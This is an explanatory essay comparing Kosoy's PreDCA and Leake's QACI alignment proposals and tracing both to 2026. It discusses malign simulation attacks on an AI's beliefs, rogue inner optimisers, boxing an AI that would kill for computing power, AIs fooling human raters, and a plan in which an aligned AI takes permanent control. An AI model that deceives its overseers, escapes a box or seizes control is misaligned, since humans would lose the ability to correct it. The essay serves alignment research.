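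To succeed, the simulator would have to push the real user past the limit. Kosoy pointed out that a simulation has to match everything the AI can see, including the user's quick replies, or the evidence will refute it. Soto suggested adding tiny delays in places the AI could not yet observe well, such as parts of the user's brain. Kosoy answered that a slightly slower user would still be within the limit. That answer is convincing for a detailed simulation, but in a coarse one, where the user does not register as an agent, the simulator could be the only user left. Kosoy considered this the more serious problem.

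Kosoy also had a more ambitious defence, based on Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. She conjectured that something similar holds in IBP for two agents in the same universe who start from compatible priors and can each see what the other sees. If a simulation is detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely, it must contain a detailed copy of the user, so the user should find the hypothesis as plausible as the AI does. In IBP neither of them gains or loses probability through a bridge rule. The AI would believe only what its user would also believe with better reasoning, and in all of those hypotheses the user would still be the AI's user.

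The theorem might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. In that case the argument could be circular, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user through these beliefs. Kosoy acknowledged that this might make the result "a useless tautology", though she saw a possible way out.

Soto wondered whether any human-made procedure could block so many kinds of attack. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist every possible attack as long as their assumptions hold, and Soto accepted the point. The comparison shows that defence can be possible even when there are many possible attacks, but it is not evidence that the agreement theorem is true.

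The threat to QACI is a forged file. A commenter told Leake that in a big enough multiverse, aliens could fake the whole scene for every possible string of data. Leake replied "i'm not confident either" and suggested that cryptography might help. In the later formalisation, a signature makes answers harder to forge, and a rule that picks the earliest matching copy is meant to exclude fakes planted later. But in the dialogue, Ritsuko still asks for help from someone who knows more physics, because a hostile alien AI might use quantum branching to produce every possible file somewhere. She also hopes the imagined users will devise a decision theory that makes such threats harmless.

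Kosoy has the stronger position on this problem. Her defence includes an argument and a theorem that someone could try to prove, while Leake offers precautions and an open question about physics. QACI's bridge rule also allows a kind of attack that IBP had blocked.

### An AI that pursues its goal

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI pursues the goal it is given, since even a perfect goal is useless if the AI doesn't pursue it. The usual fear is that an optimiser with a goal of its own will arise inside the AI during training.

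Kosoy expected PreDCA to cover this too. The AI she has in mind learns hypotheses about the world and then calculates a policy from them. She suspected that the calculation could not create a rogue optimiser because it involves no learning. A rogue optimiser would therefore have to enter as a false hypothesis, which would look like a malign simulation, and the same defences would apply. She acknowledged that modern deep learning doesn't always separate learning from calculating a policy cleanly, and said that learned estimates of how good an action is should count as part of the hypothesis.

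Soto objected that a real AI cannot examine every hypothesis and would need shortcuts for updating its beliefs. A rogue optimiser could exist in those shortcuts without being part of any hypothesis. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability "as a mathematical fact", proved or at least conjectured. Soto said this cleared up his main misunderstanding. But a reader of his summary then raised the same worry about the search for a good policy, which a guarantee about hypotheses alone would not settle, and Soto agreed that he had overlooked it.

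No such algorithm existed for PreDCA. Kosoy believed deep learning has theoretical guarantees that nobody has worked out yet. Researchers would have to discover and adapt them, or invent a different algorithm.

QACI assumes someone can already build an AI that pursues the goal it is given. One commenter complained that nobody knows how to do this, and that deciding what to do with such an AI is not the difficult part. Leake disagreed, saying "to me it kind of is". Anyone with such an AI would still need a safe goal to give it.

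Later in the dialogue, the AI only has to do its best at a mathematical problem, finding the action that Cindy's final answer would score highest. It takes that one action, perhaps a single computer command, and stops. Ritsuko expects the action to build and launch a better AI. Nothing in the world can change the problem's solution, so the AI gains nothing by tampering with Cindy. But it also doesn't care about the world. Ritsuko says that it would kill everyone for more computing power if it could, so its designers have to box it in so thoroughly that the chosen action is the only way it can affect anything.

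Leake hoped this would be much easier than making an AI that is safe in every respect. It might be, but the box has to hold a very capable system. As one commenter noted, the plan probably needs strong superintelligence to work at all, which rules out starting with a weaker AI and gradually increasing its abilities.

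## Leake's case for formal goals and the fate of both programmes, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 Leake had come to see QACI and PreDCA as examples of a single approach, which Leake called formal alignment. The approach is to design a formal goal, one stated wholly in mathematics, that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and then to build an AI that pursues it.

Leake preferred this approach mainly because a good formal goal stays good as the AI gets smarter. An AI trained to please human raters may behave well only until it is clever enough to fool them. An AI given a correct formula is dangerous early on, while it is still bad at estimating what the formula favours, but becomes safer as its abilities improve. Leake called such a goal "eventually aligned". Designers would still need to keep the AI harmless until its estimates were good enough, and Leake suggested only that they might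 control the order in which it acquires its abilities.

### Candidate goals and their true names

Leake's 2023 survey of formal goals covered five proposals and listed the "true names" that most of them need. A true name is a definition that captures a concept well enough to remain accurate under strong optimisation. Counting smiling faces on camera is a passable measure of happiness, but it is not a true name because a powerful AI could raise the count by printing photographs of smiling faces.

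| Proposal | The AI's goal | True names it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PreDCA (Kosoy) | Carry out the values of its human predecessor | Causality, agency, the AI's predecessor |
| QACI (Leake) | Pursue what a past user would have answered to a different question | Finding a piece of data in a causal world, replacing it with another |
| Insulated goal-programs (Leake) | Run a program that should eventually contain good worlds | Running a program forwards |
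| Universal alignment test (plex) | Align itself, in response to a simulation hypothesis | Parent universe, control over resources, comparing those resources with everything the AI could ever reach |
| Metaethical AI (June Ku) | Follow a direct description of ethics | None listed |

Insulated goal-programs need the least new mathematics, because computer science already defines precisely what it means to run a program. The hard part is writing the program so that the worlds inside it turn out well. The universal alignment test deliberately uses the kind of hypothesis that threatens PreDCA. Judging by the concepts it needs, the idea seems to be that an AI that suspects it is being tested by someone in a larger universe might expect to gain more by behaving well than by seizing everything it can.

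Leake understood that Kosoy had not designed PreDCA as a formal goal, but thought it might serve as one. Kosoy needs more than a goal, because in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she counts an AI as aligned if it does what is best by both the user's utility function and the user's beliefs. An AI with exactly the user's values could still cause a disaster because it started out giving too much weight to a malign simulation hypothesis. Kosoy argues that a superintelligence tied to the user's beliefs only starts from them, and then sees far more evidence. QACI's mathematics also gives weights to possible worlds, but it does not tie them to the user's beliefs.

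### Orthogonal's plan

In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit, to pursue formal alignment. In the founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake made QACI the group's main project and expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, several researchers intended to join full-time, and the group hoped to run a fellowship if it could get funding.

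Leake explained the reasoning in a longer statement that May, arguing that researchers should start with a story in which the world survives AI, even a barely plausible one, and work backwards to what it requires. In Leake's story, AI starts improving itself rapidly, developers fail to coordinate, and one organisation builds an aligned AI that takes control and keeps the world safe permanently. That AI will have rewritten itself many times, so its goal must survive the rewriting. Leake thought researchers were wasting time on questions such as what GPT-4 wants, which play no part in this story.

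Leake argued for mathematical goals because an AI may replace its concepts as it learns. Suppose engineers find the part of a neural network that represents "human" and tell the AI to protect whatever activates it. The AI later learns more biology and replaces that concept with five finer ones. The instruction may now refer to only one of them, or to nothing. A mathematical formula keeps its meaning because it does not refer to the AI's concepts. Leake's test for such a formula was whether an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given the formula as its goal. Designers would then have to build a limited AI that comes close enough to the oracle's behaviour.

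The same reasoning made Leake doubt most other alignment research. Leake thought that existing systems barely had goals, so there was little in them to align, and that any system strong enough to save the world would have killed everyone before anyone aligned it. Leake therefore thought researchers should design an aligned AI from the start and use existing models only as tools or components, and considered most published work on steering current models harmful on balance. The argument assumes that an AI becomes useful enough to help only once it is too dangerous to correct. If AI can help before that point, work on existing systems could matter a great deal.

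Leake expected the plan to save fewer than half of possible futures, perhaps no more than a tenth, but to account for most of those that were saved. Leake expected governance to gain a few years at most, and worried that warnings about AI might draw more people and governments into the race.

Leake saw the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the most likely partner because it had a similar view of the risk and the most experience. But in December 2023 Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that MIRI had turned from this kind of work to outreach and policy because it no longer expected to have time for the theory.

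### Readers' objections

One reader wanted Orthogonal to try its methods on easier problems first, such as building an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. The reader wrote that designers could ideally increase an AI's abilities gradually and stop as soon as it could end the immediate danger. Orthogonal replied that it had changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker AI could produce modest outputs such as a textbook or written advice. It also argued that maximising diamond is harder than alignment, because "diamond" needs a definition that stays valid whatever physicists discover, whereas QACI only has to point to a file and the person who answered it.

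The point about diamonds is good, but a smaller test is still needed, such as checking whether the search finds a planted file in a toy universe. The modest version also still includes the hardest step, because even a weak AI cannot score a textbook without a decent guess at what Cindy, the example user in QACI, would finally write.

Other readers doubted that morality fits into a formula. One said they told right from wrong by fuzzy pattern recognition and would not trust a formula to make their own decisions, so they would not trust one to guide an AI. Another pointed out that no equation tells a rescue robot how to get someone out of a burning house. QACI avoids part of this problem because its formula describes how to find Cindy and leaves the moral judgment to her. Her final answer must be formal, but it could define a process that keeps consulting simulated people instead of listing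 what is good. PreDCA is more vulnerable to the objection because its inference formula penalises long utility functions, and values that resist compression need long ones.

A third group questioned whether fixed goals are the right model. One commenter argued that alignment has to be a continuous process because people and AIs keep changing their values and their picture of the world, and that even the foundations of mathematics could shift. The point about mathematics is weak, because mathematicians who disagree about foundations still agree on the results of ordinary finite calculations. The point about values is more serious. Leake's approach can answer this objection only by writing a goal that allows for change, as Cindy would if she asked for people to keep their ability to reflect.

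Another reader was not convinced that generally capable systems would be strong agents pursuing a coherent goal. Leake had acknowledged in May 2023 that the systems of the time were not. The systems of 2026 are much stronger agents and can carry out long software tasks with little supervision. This does not settle the dispute, because finishing a task does not show that a system pursues one goal in every situation.

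Leake explained the absence of strong, coherent agents in 2023 by saying that people die in the worlds where someone builds one. A commenter objected that nobody can check what happens in other worlds. The explanation also gives no reason to think such agents are easy to build. If nine worlds in ten would already have ended were they easy to build, and none were they hard, then survival is ten times as likely if they are hard, which is evidence that they are. Someone who counts only the worlds with survivors gets no evidence either way.

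### Kosoy's search for guarantees

Kosoy also wants a mathematical account of a good AI, but she looks for algorithms with provable performance. The usual guarantee is a regret bound, a limit on how far an algorithm's total score falls short of the best possible policy's. If regret after T steps is never more than √T, the algorithm has lost at most 10 points after 100 steps and at most 100 points after 10,000, so the limit on its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the score measures what people care about, a regret bound also guarantees safety.

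Most known regret bounds assume that no mistake is permanent. If one of two buttons brings lasting success, the other causes permanent ruin, and nothing shows which is which, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. In earlier work, Kosoy let the AI hand control to a human who could press the same buttons. If the human never makes a ruinous choice and sometimes makes the best one, the AI can keep to actions it is fairly confident the human might take. It asks for help less and less often and still approaches the best score. These assumptions about people are generous, but Kosoy's method is to start with simplifications that keep the core of a problem intact, solve that version, and then weaken the assumptions.

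Simplicity alone doesn't make a world easy to learn either. A random 20-bit password takes only about 20 bits to write down, but an agent that is told only whether each full guess is right needs about half a million guesses on average. A useful theory has to identify the kinds of structure an agent can learn quickly.

Kosoy thinks deep learning must already exploit some such structure. In general, training a neural network can be intractable even when the network can represent the right answer, yet the same methods work on text, sound and images. She told Petillo that the real world probably has some simple property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it is built from parts that can be understood separately. Theorists had results only for simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers.

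If someone finds the missing theory, Kosoy hopes to combine it with her own to prove things about deep learning systems. Her work might also lead to entirely new algorithms, or to simple provable ones that engineers could imitate. She thinks experiments alone would not be enough, because a trend can hold for years and then break when systems reach a new regime. In 2023 she thought dangerous AI was several decades away, which left more time for theory than Leake expected.

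### PreDCA under new names

In late 2022 Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. The following year she renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and later Computational Superimitation. IBP became Formal Computational Realism. She wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the protocol was not the main reason for her research. She thought the case for a general theory of agents was much stronger, and expected the theory to help with other alignment proposals too.

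"Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals much better than that agent does. Kosoy pointed out that the AI can infer a user's utility function more or less perfectly only if the user is close to an ideal agent, but then there is little left to improve. With an ordinary user, mistakes in the inference might cancel out whatever the AI gains by being smarter.

The AI therefore needs an advantage that does not depend on the user being bad at pursuing their goals. Kosoy considered giving it extra sensors or actions, but an AI that receives the experiences of a happy person has not made the person happy. She also feared such an AI would be too weak to compete. She preferred to give it faster hardware. The AI could then do better by computing more, even if the user pursued their goals nearly as well as a human brain allows.

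She had not settled whether the AI should model its user as an IBP agent or as a conventional agent separate from its environment. Modelling the user as an IBP agent originally meant accepting the monotonicity principle for human values. A later edit to the report describes the monotonicity problem as having a "seemingly satisfactory solution", though the 2025 revision of IBP left its effect on learning unresolved.

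Kosoy called the protocol informal in 2023. She planned to formalise a toy version with unrealistic assumptions, then a version that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped for a century. A practical system would be attempted only after that. In April 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still presented Physicalist Superimitation as a proposed solution to alignment, but it revised the underlying theory and did not supply the toy version.

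Kosoy's spouse, Marcus Ogren, wrote in a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the protocol mattered mainly as a proof of concept, because it showed that an unfinished theory could already produce an alignment proposal. Ogren thought other researchers were far more likely to borrow individual parts than to complete a provably aligned AI. This assessment is more modest than that of Kosoy, who had ranked the protocol first in 2022, and it fits the state of the mathematics better. Another commenter found the agenda elegant but overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with plans to automate alignment research.

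Kosoy still hoped to align a full superintelligence. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy argued that doing this "via PSI or something in that vein" (PSI is Physicalist Superimitation) may be easier than aligning a deliberately restricted AI. Leake, too, wanted an AI that could act on its own at any level of ability. But Kosoy thought such a project should promise everyone else that it would obey international law unless breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, and that nobody would predictably regret having supported the project or having failed to oppose it.

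### Both programmes by December 2026

Kosoy's research programme has continued, with little money and few people. She has said that it has more problems ready to work on than competent researchers. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) planned to train two to four researchers over a summer, with stipends and a two-week workshop. Applicants needed experience proving original theorems. She reported modest interest, then cancelled the mentorship programme for lack of funding. In January 2026 she invited applications again, as one of several mentors at the PIBBSS summer fellowship.

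The recent papers mostly concern the foundations. Kosoy lists *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel as first author, which uses infra-Bayesian sets of distributions and concerns the kind of guarantee her programme needs. Another paper studies learners that may give several answers to one question. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, followed in May 2025. A paper on sequence prediction that links to the 2023 report appeared in April 2026. None of this work formalises PreDCA.

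There seems to be no comparable stream of work on QACI. Its last major public version appears to be the formalisation that Leake and Persson published in June 2023, and the founding announcement still heads Leake's profile on the forum LessWrong. Work may have continued out of public view, because Orthogonal said from the start that it would leave posts unlisted by default to avoid helping anyone build more powerful AI. But the significant progress that Leake expected within months to years has not appeared in public.

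In an undated comment, Leake wrote that donating money to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, would do more good than investing it in the chipmaker Nvidia, even if the investor later donated the profits to such groups. Leake was more favourable to political action here than in a statement of May 2023. Kosoy also supports campaigning for a pause, but she argues that a pause only gains time, which researchers would still need to use to develop the theory.
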